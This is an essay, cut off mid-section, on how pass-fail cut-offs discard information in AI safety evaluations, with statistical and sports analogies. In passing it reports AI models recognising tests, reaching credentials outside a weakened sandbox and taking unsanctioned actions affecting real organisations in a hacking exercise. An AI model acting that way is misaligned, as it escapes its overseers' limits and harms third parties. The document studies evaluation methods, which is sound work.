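# What Pass-Fail Safety Evaluations Lose as Predictors of AI Behaviour

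## What a pass-fail safety evaluation records and what it leaves out

A safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model does something harmful, or could be made to. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. The public often hears the result as a pass or a fail, depending on whether the model stayed under some limit. That verdict is usually based on a graded score, meaning any result with more than two possible values, such as the share of answers that were harmful or a rating of how harmful they were. People use both the verdict and the score to predict how the model will behave later, but the two can support quite different predictions.

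### How an evaluation runs

An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides evaluation design into deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean. In a test of whether a chatbot helps people plan violent crimes, for example, the evaluator writes or borrows a set of prompts, perhaps a thousand, and sends each one to the model. The model chooses each word partly by chance from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and instructions the next. A judge, typically a second language model working from written criteria, though it may be a person, then reads and labels each response. The evaluator adds up the labels, and somebody uses the total to decide whether to release the model.

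Some models act as agents, meaning they run commands and use software instead of only answering. The evaluator gives these models tasks rather than prompts, and the judge reads a transcript of their actions. The steps are otherwise the same.

CSET warns that most of what an evaluator can measure is a proxy for the risk in question. To assess a model's usefulness for a biological attack, for example, an evaluator might test whether it gives accurate laboratory advice. The reader then has to infer the real-world risk from the result, and that inference is uncertain whether the result is a pass-fail verdict or a graded score.

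### Where the cut-offs fall

A cut-off is the score that separates a pass from a fail. An evaluation can apply one to each response, each prompt or the total, and many evaluations apply cut-offs at more than one of these levels.

A judge who must label a response "harmful" or "harmless" gives the same label to a vague hint and a complete recipe. Sometimes the judge grades the response and the developer applies the cut-off afterwards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a current case from the AI company Anthropic. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for how far test awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being evaluated, shaped what the model did. Anthropic published the share of transcripts scoring 6 or higher, which was 43% for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that scored 5 on every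 transcript would get 0%, and so would a model that scored 1 on every transcript. The cut-off is at 6 because from that score upwards the judge has tied the awareness to a concrete choice, whereas at lower scores the evidence of awareness is weak or unconnected to anything the model does. Even so, the published figure would not show a shift from mostly 2s to mostly 5s between one model and the next.

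Evaluators often sample each prompt once. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful answer one time in a hundred. This chance is the prompt's elicitation probability, which researchers also use to forecast rare behaviour. A single sample will be harmless 99 times in 100, and the evaluator will then record the prompt as safe. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the evaluator would need about 300 samples.

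A small chance of failure on every prompt raises the total number of failures, but an evaluation that samples each prompt once can't distinguish it from consistent failure on a few prompts. Suppose a model gives 2 harmful responses to 1,000 prompts. Two of the prompts might fail every time and the other 998 never, or every prompt might fail once in 500 tries on average. In the first case, the developer can find the two bad prompts and train the model on them. In the second case, no prompt stands out, and a user who asks any one of the questions 500 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

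When the cut-off is applied to the total, it determines what the developer does next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the test report published with the model, contains both graded results and verdicts. The graded results show that the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In its verdicts, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2).

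An overall verdict can stay the same while the evidence behind it changes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next system card, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams worked on biological tasks with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, too, fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have reversed it. When a developer does not state its cut-off, readers of the verdict do not learn the margin, which is how far the score lies from the cut-off and on which side.

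### Three models and a 5% rule

The harmful-response rate, the share of a model's responses on a test set that the judge marks as harmful, is a graded score even though each label is binary. On 1,000 prompts it can take 1,001 values. The binary labels remove the difference between a bad answer and a terrible one, but the rate still separates a model that fails often from one that fails rarely. The evaluation becomes pass-fail, and loses that distinction too, only when it applies a second cut-off to the rate itself.

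In a hypothetical example, a developer passes a model if at most 5% of its responses to 1,000 test prompts are harmful. Model A gives 2 harmful responses (0.2%), model B gives 48 (4.8%) and model C gives 52 (5.2%), so A and B pass and C fails.

A and B get the same verdict, though B's rate of harmful answers is 24 times A's. Over a million requests like those in the test, A would give about 2,000 harmful answers and B about 48,000. Anyone who knew only the verdicts would have to make the same forecast for both.

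B and C have opposite verdicts, but the data barely distinguish them. The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between the measured value and the value that an endless test would give. It equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of prompts. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for each of B and C, and about 1 point for the difference between them, which is only 0.4 points. If their true rates are exactly 4.8% and 5.2%, B would fail a fresh set of 1,000 prompts about one time in three, and C would pass one about four times in ten. The gap between A and B, by contrast, is more than six times its standard error.

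So the verdict discards a difference that is almost certainly real and keeps one that may well be noise. How much information a cut-off loses on average depends on where the scores cluster. If nearly every model scored either 0.2% or 40%, a 5% rule would lose little. The graded score also misleads when reported without its standard error, since a reader who sees 4.8% beside 5.2% may well conclude that B is safer.

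### What existing benchmarks report

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed tests that evaluators reuse to compare models. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only measure is the proportion of results that fall on one side of a binary, such as biased or unbiased, harmful or harmless, or attack succeeded or failed. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on the benchmark makers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

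The review describes the 79% as reducing safety to pass-fail rates, but a rate is itself a graded score. These benchmarks all apply a cut-off to each response, so they lose information about severity. The reported proportions still show the difference between models A and B, which is lost later, when someone applies a limit to the proportion.

Yu and colleagues also criticise how benchmarks report rates, a problem that affects graded scores as much as pass-fail verdicts. Benchmarks typically report a rate without a confidence interval, and some call it the probability of unsafe behaviour, as if users sent the test prompts in the same proportions as the test. A better forecast of harm in use would also account for how common each kind of request is, which the benchmark doesn't measure. To show the difference this makes, they multiply the share of requests that an older model, Claude 3 Haiku,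 failed to refuse by how common such requests are in a large collection of real conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of requests for hateful or toxic content, a ratio of a little over two. Hateful or toxic requests are also more common, so the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, and the ratio grows to about six.

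### One set of rates, several verdicts

Figures from November 2026 show how much a pass-fail result depends on the cut-off. Developers commonly run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the earlier Claude Mythos 5 in 39% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The table applies four hypothetical cut-offs to these rates.

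| Highest rate allowed | Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) | Opus 5.5 (3.3%) | Mythos 5 (39%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | fail | fail | fail |
| 3.2% | pass | fail | fail |
| 5% | pass | pass | fail |
| 40% | pass | pass | pass |

A 5% limit separates the one model whose rate is far higher from the other two. Limits of 1% and 40% give all three models the same verdict, so the results don't show how they differ. The 3.2% limit is the worst of the four because it groups Opus 5.5 with a model whose rate is nearly twelve times as high, and separates it from Mythos 5.2, whose rate differs by only 0.2 points. An evaluator would need about 60,000 independent scenarios per model to establish a difference that small at the usual 95% confidence level.

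Pass-fail results also depend on how the evaluator defines failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a similar Anthropic evaluation, in which the model gets a routine task and something outside a weak sandbox would help to finish it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models had. On the same transcripts, recent models do much worse if the judge counts every step outside the sandbox as a failure than if it counts only what the model does with what it finds there. A single pass-fail label per transcript forces the evaluator to choose one of these definitions, whereas separate grades for staying inside, looking outside and misusing what was there would preserve both distinctions.

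### What counts as later behaviour

Predictive signal is how much knowing an evaluation result improves a forecast of a specific later behaviour. Whether a graded score predicts better than a pass-fail verdict therefore depends on which behaviour is being forecast, and there are at least three candidates.

The most natural thing for a safety evaluation to predict is how the same model behaves in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use found workarounds, in which the model got round an obstacle, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A test of ordinary size will usually miss events this rare. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts would record no failures about nine times in ten, and the graded score would then add nothing to the pass-fail verdict.

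Forecasters may instead care about the model's successor, since developers are often about to replace a model by the time anyone has studied it closely. A forecaster who expected Mythos 5.2 to have the same sandbox rate as Mythos 5 would have been wrong by a factor of more than twelve. Developers train against the failures they find, so a bad score can be a poor forecast of the next model's behaviour because somebody acted on it.

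Later behaviour can also mean the same model's result in another evaluation, which is the easiest kind to check and the furthest from what most people want to know. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 35%). This is consistent with the model's high rate in the weakened sandbox, but it doesn't show that the sandbox rate predicted it, because the institute published its findings in August and Pogorelec reported the sandbox rates in November. A proper back-test, which checks past evaluation results against what the models then did, requires many models and scores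 that came first.

People who work with these results take roughly three positions on the cut-off. Advocates of graded scores argue that a pass-fail verdict discards information forecasters need, and that evaluators should publish the score itself and base predictions on it. Defenders of pass-fail verdicts reply that someone must eventually decide whether to release the model, and that a limit fixed in advance is clearer, easier to enforce and harder to over-interpret than a decimal score. A third group would keep the pass-fail label for each item, where judges can apply it reliably, and combine many of these labels into a graded score.

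## The case for graded scores: what a cut-off costs in statistics

Someone who knows that a model gave harmful answers to 4.8% of prompts can work out whether it passed under any limit, including the developer's, but nobody can work out the 4.8% from the pass alone. Advocates of graded scores base their case on this difference. People can learn everything about the model's later behaviour from the score that they could learn from the verdict, and possibly more.

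Information theorists call the general rule the data processing inequality. Mutual information, written I, measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is the score, V is a verdict that depends only on S, and Y is any later behaviour, then

I(V; Y) ≤ I(S; Y).

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that extends the point to decisions. Someone deciding whether to release a model can do at least as well with the score as with the verdict, however bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the inequality to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Kaur points out that relabelling or aggregating the results cannot make them stronger evidence.

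The inequality holds only if the verdict depends on the score alone. A rule such as "at most 5% harmful" meets this condition. Experts who also read transcripts may base their verdict on information that no single score contains, and Anthropic's judgements about biological weapons draw on many results in this way. Even when the condition is met, the inequality only shows that the score is at least as informative as the verdict. The verdict may lose none of the score's information about later behaviour or nearly all of it, depending on where the cut-off lies and how that behaviour varies with the score.

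### Cohen's formula

In statistics, dichotomising means turning a graded score into two categories. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983), by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, gives the standard estimate of what is lost.

Suppose an evaluator scores many models, and someone later measures how each one behaves. Call the score X and the later behaviour Y, and put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (the typical distance from the mean). Cohen assumes that X and Y are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the average Y changes in a straight line with X. On this scale the slope of the line is the correlation r, so models with score X have an average Y of rX. The square of r is the share of the variation in Y that the score explains.

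Now the evaluator applies a cut-off at c. Let the verdict D be 1 for models above c and 0 for the rest. Let p be the share of models on one side, and let h be the height of the bell curve at c, which is exp(−c²/2)/√(2π). The covariance of D and X is the integral of x times the curve from c upwards, and this integral equals h. Since Y averages rX at every value of X, the covariance of D and Y is rh. To turn a covariance into a correlation, divide it by both standard deviations, which are 1 for Y and √(p(1 − p)) for D. The correlation between the verdict and the later behaviour is therefore

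r × e, where e = h / √(p(1 − p)).

The factor e is also the correlation between the verdict and the score. Cohen derived the formula by comparing two kinds of correlation coefficient, and *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) derives it the same way.

For a cut-off at the mean, h is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so e is 0.798. Its square, 0.637, is the share of the explained variation that remains. Cohen's abstract gives this as 0.647, which is an error. The table gives these quantities for cut-offs further from the mean. Cohen calculated e² for cut-offs up to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the last two rows use the same formula.

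| Cut-off, in standard deviations from the mean | Share of models beyond it | e | e² | If the score explains 16% of the variation, the verdict explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.798 | 0.637 | 10.2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.762 | 0.581 | 9.3% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.662 | 0.439 | 7.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.519 | 0.269 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.362 | 0.131 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.121 | 0.015 | 0.2% |

A pass-fail verdict with its cut-off at the mean loses a little over a third of the variation that the full score explains, and one with its cut-off about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean loses half. These are fractions of whatever the score can predict. If a model's harmful-response rate were unrelated to its behaviour in use, the verdict and the score would be equally useless, and Cohen's formula can't be used to test whether the two are related.

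### Cut-offs in the tail

Safety limits often fall in the lower rows of the table, because developers set them to catch unusual models. If 1 model in 44 fails, the cut-off is 2 standard deviations from the mean, and the pass-fail result explains about 13% as much variation as the graded score does.

The loss is this large because a pass is so common. With that cut-off, models that fail have an average score 2.37 standard deviations above the mean, while models that pass average only 0.06 below it. If the score correlates at 0.30 with some later harm, a fail should raise the forecast of that harm by 0.71 standard deviations, and a pass should lower it by less than 0.02. A fail is therefore quite informative but rare, and forecasters usually see a pass, which hardly changes their forecast.

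The same pattern appears in disease mapping, where researchers often turn a continuous health measurement into "diseased" or "healthy" before estimating how common a disease is. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) compares the information about average prevalence before and after the cut, and finds the largest loss when prevalence is close to 0% or 100%.

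Harmful-response rates probably don't follow a bell curve, since many models score close to zero and a few score far higher. Cohen argues that the formula still works for ordinary departures from normality, with multipliers perhaps 1% to 15% higher in real data, but makes an exception for extreme skew. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (2006), note that a cut at the median of an exponential distribution, which peaks at zero and has a long tail, keeps only 48% of the information, against about 65% for a normal one. A cut-off far into the tail, however, can lose less with an exponential distribution than with a normal one. If later behaviour still rises in a straight line with the score, failing the top 2.3% keeps about a third of the explained variation, compared with 13% for a normal distribution. That is still a heavy loss, but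 the last two rows of the table may overstate it for skewed scores.

### What the loss does to a back-test

The cases in a back-test of safety evaluations are models, which are scarce. A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect a real relationship. Cohen takes a true correlation of 0.30, a sample of 80 cases and the usual 5% significance test. With the full scores, the power is 0.78. Splitting the scores into two groups at the mean lowers it to 0.57, the same power as 50 cases with full scores. Splitting them 1 standard deviation from the mean lowers it to 0.43, equivalent to 35 cases.

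A researcher can make up for the loss with more data. In Cohen's example, reaching a power of 0.80 takes 84 cases with full scores, 133 with a cut at the mean and roughly 190 with a cut 1 standard deviation from the mean. By the same arithmetic, a cut at 2 standard deviations would require about 660 cases, and few researchers running a back-test could find that many comparable models.

MacCallum and colleagues show the effect in a single simulated sample. They drew 50 cases from a population in which two variables had a correlation of 0.40, and got a sample correlation of 0.30, which was statistically significant. When they split one variable at its median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. When they split the second variable too, it fell to 0.06.

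Chance can also hide the loss, especially in small samples. In another simulation, MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a true correlation of 0.30, and the median split raised the correlation in 24% of them. With samples of 300, it did so in about 4%. So if a back-test of a few dozen models finds that pass-fail verdicts predicted better than scores, the result may be due to chance.

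Back-tests often cut both the evaluation score and the later behaviour, which is also recorded as a yes or no, such as whether an incident occurred. Cohen calculates that cutting both variables at their means leaves about 40% of the explained variation, equivalent to reducing the sample from 80 cases to 32. He multiplies the correlation by 0.798 once for each cut, which MacCallum and colleagues identify as an error. The exact correlation after both cuts is 2·arcsin(r)/π, where r is the original correlation. The difference is trivial when r is 0.30 (0.194 against Cohen's 0.191), but for strong correlations Cohen's method exaggerates the loss.

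In *Dichotomisation (1)*, Evans (2024) confirms the correction with a simulation of 5,000 cases. The correlation fell from 0.844 to 0.673 when one variable was split at a cut-off, and to 0.634 when both were. With both split, the exact formula gives 0.64, whereas Cohen's shortcut would give 0.54. When Evans moved both cut-offs to split the cases nine to one, the correlation fell further, to 0.571.

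### A medical example

*The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) gives an example from research on primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. Bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, is a strong predictor of how long patients survive. A model that used each patient's actual bilirubin level explained 31% more of the variability in the data than one that recorded only whether the level was above or below the median.

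In their fuller account, Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei derive the figure from data on 207 patients in a drug trial, 105 of whom died. The model with median splits explained 46.5% of the variation and the continuous model explained 60.8%, a gain of 14 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms. The weaker model split age as well as bilirubin, so the gain doesn't come from bilirubin alone. They also call the figure a slight overestimate, because they used the same data to choose the shape of the continuous model.

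The gain looks smaller if the goal is only to rank patients. The c-index is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. It rose from 0.778 with the median splits to 0.814 with the continuous measurements.

Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei also searched for the best cut-off, but this raised the explained variation only to 49.4%. When no effect exists, a researcher who tries every cut-off and keeps the most impressive result will still find a "significant" effect 25% to 50% of the time. In the liver data, the best cut-off was age 65, and patients above it appeared to die at 4.2 times the rate of younger ones. When the researchers chose cut-offs on one half of the patients and applied them to the other half, in 50 random splits, the typical ratio was 1.8. A developer who sets a safety limit after seeing the scores likewise risks exaggerating the difference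 between passing and failing models.

Cut-offs can also distort comparisons. By chance, the two arms of the drug trial had slightly different bilirubin levels, so the researchers had to adjust for bilirubin before judging the drug. When they split bilirubin at the median, the drug appeared to reduce the death rate by 24%, a result that could easily have been chance. When they used the full measurements, the reduction was 39% and statistically significant. Researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a safety score predicts harm beyond what a model's general capability predicts. If they record capability only as "high" or "low", some of its effect will remain mixed up with that of the safety score.

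Cut-offs can still be used for decisions. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei recommend building the prediction from the full measurements and dividing only the final risk score into groups. They did this with the liver patients and got four groups, with chances of surviving three years ranging from about 25% to 90%. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, likewise says that doctors may need categories to decide on treatment, but statisticians don't need them for the analysis.

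Altman and Royston remark that the loss from grouping scores can be quite small with four or five groups instead of two. If scores are normally distributed, four equal-sized groups keep 86% of the explained variation and five keep 90%, compared with 64% for two. An evaluator who grades severity on a five-point scale may therefore lose little information compared with one who uses a finer scale.

### When a cut-off loses nothing

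A pass-fail verdict can predict later behaviour as well as the score does if that behaviour jumps at the cut-off and is otherwise flat. Evans gives the example of a good thermostat, which switches the heating on below a set temperature. To predict whether the heating is running, you only need to know whether the room is above or below that temperature. AI developers create a similar jump when they release every model that passes and no model that fails, so the verdict predicts release perfectly.

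The cut-off must be at the step, however. If the thermostat switches at 18 degrees and an observer records only whether the room is above or below 21, the observer can't tell a room at 17, where the heating is on, from one at 19, where it is off. A dangerous ability might conceivably appear all at once, for example when a model becomes reliable enough to finish every stage of a cyberattack. A safety limit would capture that jump only if the developer already knew where it was.

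The verdict also loses no information if all the differences within each group are noise. MacCallum and colleagues accept this principle, but say that a researcher who relies on it should show that the cases fall into two types, not assume it. Statistical methods can help, including ones that test whether the scores come from two overlapping distributions.

An imprecise score doesn't by itself justify a cut-off, because there can still be a real difference between two models in the same group, as there was between models A and B under the 5% rule. Cohen explains that measurement error and dichotomising are separate losses. Error weakens the correlation between the score and later behaviour, and the cut-off then multiplies what remains by e.

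### When a score predicts worse than its verdict

The data processing inequality compares the best possible forecast from the score with the best possible forecast from the verdict, but forecasters don't always find the best one. Many fit a straight line, so that each extra point on the score adds the same amount to the forecast. This can be less accurate than a forecast based only on the pass-fail verdict.

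Cohen's table shows how much worse a straight line through the score can do than the verdict. Since e is the correlation between the score and the verdict, e² is also the share of the variation that the line explains when an outcome switches from 0 to 1 exactly at the cut-off. For a cut-off 2 standard deviations from the mean, the line explains 13% of the variation, while the verdict explains all of it. The inequality still holds, because a forecaster with the score could plot the results, notice the jump at the cut-off and use it.

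Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, allows dichotomising only when the scores are highly skewed or when their relationship with the other variable isn't a straight line. Both seem likely for harmful-response rates. Even in these situations, Cohen prefers to fit a curve to the full scores, and the liver study supports that advice. A straight line fitted the effect of bilirubin poorly, so the researchers used its logarithm, on which a doubling from 20 to 40 is the same size as one from 100 to 200. When they adjusted the drug comparison for bilirubin, even the poorly fitting straight line gave the same answer as the logarithm, while the median split gave a different one.

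Forecasters of AI behaviour have less data. Researchers can see the shape of a curve with 207 patients, but a dozen models may be too few to distinguish a curve from a step, and a flexible formula may fit chance patterns in those models and fail on the next one. A pass-fail verdict can then predict better than a badly fitted score. This happens because there is too little data to show how the score relates to behaviour, not because the score lacks information.

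### What a clean result leaves open

Many safety tests find no failures. A graded score of "0% harmful" is then hardly more informative than a pass unless the reader also knows the number of trials.

If trials are independent and each has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so this rate is about 3/n. With 95% confidence, then, no failures in 300 trials means a true rate of at most about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit this rule to Hanley and urge surgeons to remember it when colleagues claim that a new kind of operation has no complications. They recommend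 it for samples larger than 30.

Smaller samples need the exact calculation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a procedure for testing AI evaluators, describes a check of 20 components that found no false alarms. The exact upper limit on the false-alarm rate was 13.9%. This was below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance, so the official result was "safety confirmed". A reader who saw only those words might not realise that a false-alarm rate of one in eight was still possible.

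Kaur applies the same calculation to AI benchmarks. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.57%, and one that gives none to 2,100 could have a rate of up to 0.14%. How strongly a clean result favours a lower rate depends on the rates being compared. A clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14, but towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

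These limits assume independent trials, but benchmark makers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the families statistically when the effect is large. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, so a model could answer every benchmark prompt safely and still fail often on a kind of request the benchmark leaves out.

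One of Kaur's examples is a cut-off applied to each prompt. For its older model Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that on four prompts the model had produced at least one response more harmful than a fixed refusal. A forecaster would want the harmful share of all 1,640 responses, because users receive individual responses. Nobody can calculate that share from the published figures, because the number of harmful responses could be anywhere from 4, if each of those prompts failed once, to 20, if they failed every time.

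When no response fails a safety test, an evaluator can still learn something by grading how close each one came to failing. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, who also flags borderline answers, counts a more common event, which a test of ordinary size is more likely to detect. For example, two models might each give no complete instructions for a weapon in 520 attempts, while one gives partial instructions 2 times and the other 40. Pass-fail labels that count only complete instructions would score the two models the same, but graded scores would show the difference. That difference would improve a forecast of serious failures to the extent that models that give partial instructions more often also give complete ones more often.

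## The case from sport: point differentials and win-loss records

Cohen's formula gives how much predictive power a cut-off loses under idealised assumptions. Sport can test the formula against real data, because every game produces both a graded score and a win-or-lose result. A team's point differential is the points it scores minus the points it concedes, and the team wins if the difference is above zero. Leagues have published both measures for decades, so analysts can compare how well each one predicts later games.

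### The Pythagorean formula

In the 1980s the baseball writer Bill James proposed a formula for how many games a team ought to win, given the runs it scores (RS) and the runs it allows (RA):

expected share of wins = RS² / (RS² + RA²).

The Pythagorean formula, named for its squared terms, estimates a team's share of wins by dividing the square of its runs scored by the sum of the squares of its runs scored and runs allowed. In *The Relation Between Runs and Wins*, Marchi applies it to the 2011 Boston Red Sox, who scored 875 runs and allowed 737. Their expected share is 765,625 / (765,625 + 543,169), or 58.5%, which is 95 wins over a 162-game season. Boston won 90 and missed the play-offs by one game. It won by an average of 4.3 runs and lost by an average of 3.5, so many of its extra runs came in games it would have won anyway.

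James meant the formula as a forecast. According to Rothman's *A New Formula to Predict a Team's Winning Percentage* (2014), he reasoned that the runs a team has scored and allowed predict its future results better than its record does, at least once the season is well under way. If a team has won 45 games and lost 37 but its runs imply that it should have won half its games or fewer, the formula predicts that its record will get worse.

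But much of the formula's reputation rests on how well it fits the same season that supplied the runs. In Marchi's data on 660 team-seasons since 2001, its typical error is about 4 wins. That doesn't show that runs predict better than records, because a team's record fits its own season with no error at all. A test by Baseball Prospectus has a similar problem. It correlated each team's run differential after every game with its differential at the end of the season. The two figures share more games as the season goes on, so the correlation must rise to 1 by the last day. A fair test has to use games that the predictor hasn't already counted.

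### Predicting the rest of the season

Rogers (2021), in *What is run differential good for?*, used every regular-season Major League Baseball game from 1960 to 2019 to compare each team's win-loss record after each game with the record implied by its runs scored and allowed. When the two differed by at least 5 percentage points, or about eight wins over a full season, Rogers examined the team's remaining games. For much of the season, the later record moved towards the run-based figure about 75% of the time. In the first half of the season, about 60% of teams moved at least halfway to that figure, and just over 40% reached or passed it.

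Rogers assumes that a useless predictor would get the direction right 50% of the time, which is too low a baseline. A team that has won 65% of its first 40 games has usually had some luck, and its record will probably fall back towards 50% whatever its run differential. The records implied by run differentials tend to be less extreme than actual records, so they often predict the same movement towards 50%. Some of the 75% accuracy therefore comes from this movement, which could be predicted without any data on runs.

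*The Shrinkage of the Pythagorean exponents* predicts each team's remaining games from those it has already played, using 21 National Basketball Association (NBA) seasons from 1993-94 to 2013-14. In basketball, the Pythagorean formula fits a finished season best with an exponent of about 14 instead of 2. For forecasts made a fifth of the way through a season, the best exponent is 63% as large, which pulls every team's forecast towards the average. A forecast from the win-loss record has to shrink more, to 49% of its original size, because early win-loss records contain more luck than early point totals.

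With both forecasts corrected, the ratio of points scored to points allowed still predicted better than the record. Its average squared error was 11% lower a fifth of the way through the season, 5% lower at the halfway point and 2% lower with a tenth of the season left. The advantage shrinks partly because luck evens out as a team plays more games, and partly because chance dominates the few games that remain. The choice of measure mattered little for predicting single games. When they ignored home advantage, five methods, two of which used only wins and losses, each picked the winner in 65.4% to 66.2% of 17,184 games.

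The advantage of run differential over win-loss record can nearly disappear over longer periods. Kline's *Not All Runs are Created Equal, Part 2* (2021) used MLB teams' results in one season to predict their records in the next, with data from 2011 to 2020. Win-loss record explained 27.7% of the variation and run differential explained 28.3%. The typical error fell from 6.54 percentage points to 6.51, a difference of about a twentieth of a win over a season. Kline concludes that the gain is arguably too small to be significant.

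A forecaster may also gain more from other information than from a better measure of the same results. A Fox Sports analysis of ten years of baseball found that preseason projections correlated far more strongly with teams' results over the rest of the season than teams' records after about two months did.

### One game and its rematch

KenPom, the statistician Ken Pomeroy's college basketball site, has a simpler test. It covers ten years of cases in which two teams met twice in a season, once on each team's home court. A table groups the cases by the home team's margin in the first game and shows how that team did in the away rematch.

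| Margin in the home game | Cases | Share of away rematches won | Average margin in rematch | Standard deviation of rematch margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost by 41 to 50 | 3 | 0% | −21.0 | 9.6 |
| Lost by 31 to 40 | 61 | 4.9% | −19.6 | 12.9 |
| Lost by 21 to 30 | 304 | 12.8% | −13.8 | 12.9 |
| Lost by 11 to 20 | 1,412 | 17.7% | −10.1 | 11.8 |
| Lost by 1 to 10 | 3,140 | 25.9% | −7.2 | 11.7 |
| Won by 1 to 10 | 3,933 | 38.6% | −3.2 | 11.9 |
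| Won by 11 to 20 | 2,535 | 51.7% | 0.2 | 12.0 |
| Won by 21 to 30 | 784 | 60.3% | 3.3 | 12.0 |
| Won by 31 to 40 | 205 | 73.7% | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| Won by 41 or more | 37 | 86.5% | 11.0 | 11.9 |

Someone who knew only that the home team had won would give it a 46.5% chance of winning the rematch, the average for all winners. The actual figure ranged from 38.6% for narrow winners to 86.5% for the most dominant. Teams that won by 1 to 10 points had a rematch win rate only 4 percentage points higher than teams that lost by 1 to 10, but nearly 11 percentage points lower than teams that won by 31 to 40. The win-loss cut-off separated similar teams and grouped different ones, as the 5% rule did with Models A, B and C.

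These figures also allow a check on Cohen's formula. The ten bands explain about 12.6% of the variation in rematch margins. Who won the first game explains about 8.5%, or 67% as much. Home teams won 60% of the first games, and the formula gives 62% for a cut-off that splits cases 60 to 40. Grouping margins into ten-point bands loses a little information, so the true ratio is probably even closer to the formula's.

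The spread in the last column is about 12 points in almost every band, so a large first margin predicts the rematch about as precisely as a small one. That spread is also wide compared with the differences between neighbouring bands. KenPom warns against reading much into any single game, and teams that won the first game by exactly 30 points won the rematch by an average of only 4. Part of that drop comes from losing home advantage. Most of the rest occurs because these teams usually play opponents of similar strength, so a 30-point win tends to involve a lot of luck.

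### How many games a margin is worth

An analyst can express the advantage of margins as a number of games. Suppose a team's margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the analyst wants to estimate the team's strength, μ/σ. If the analyst knows σ, dividing the average margin over n games by σ gives an estimate with variance 1/n.

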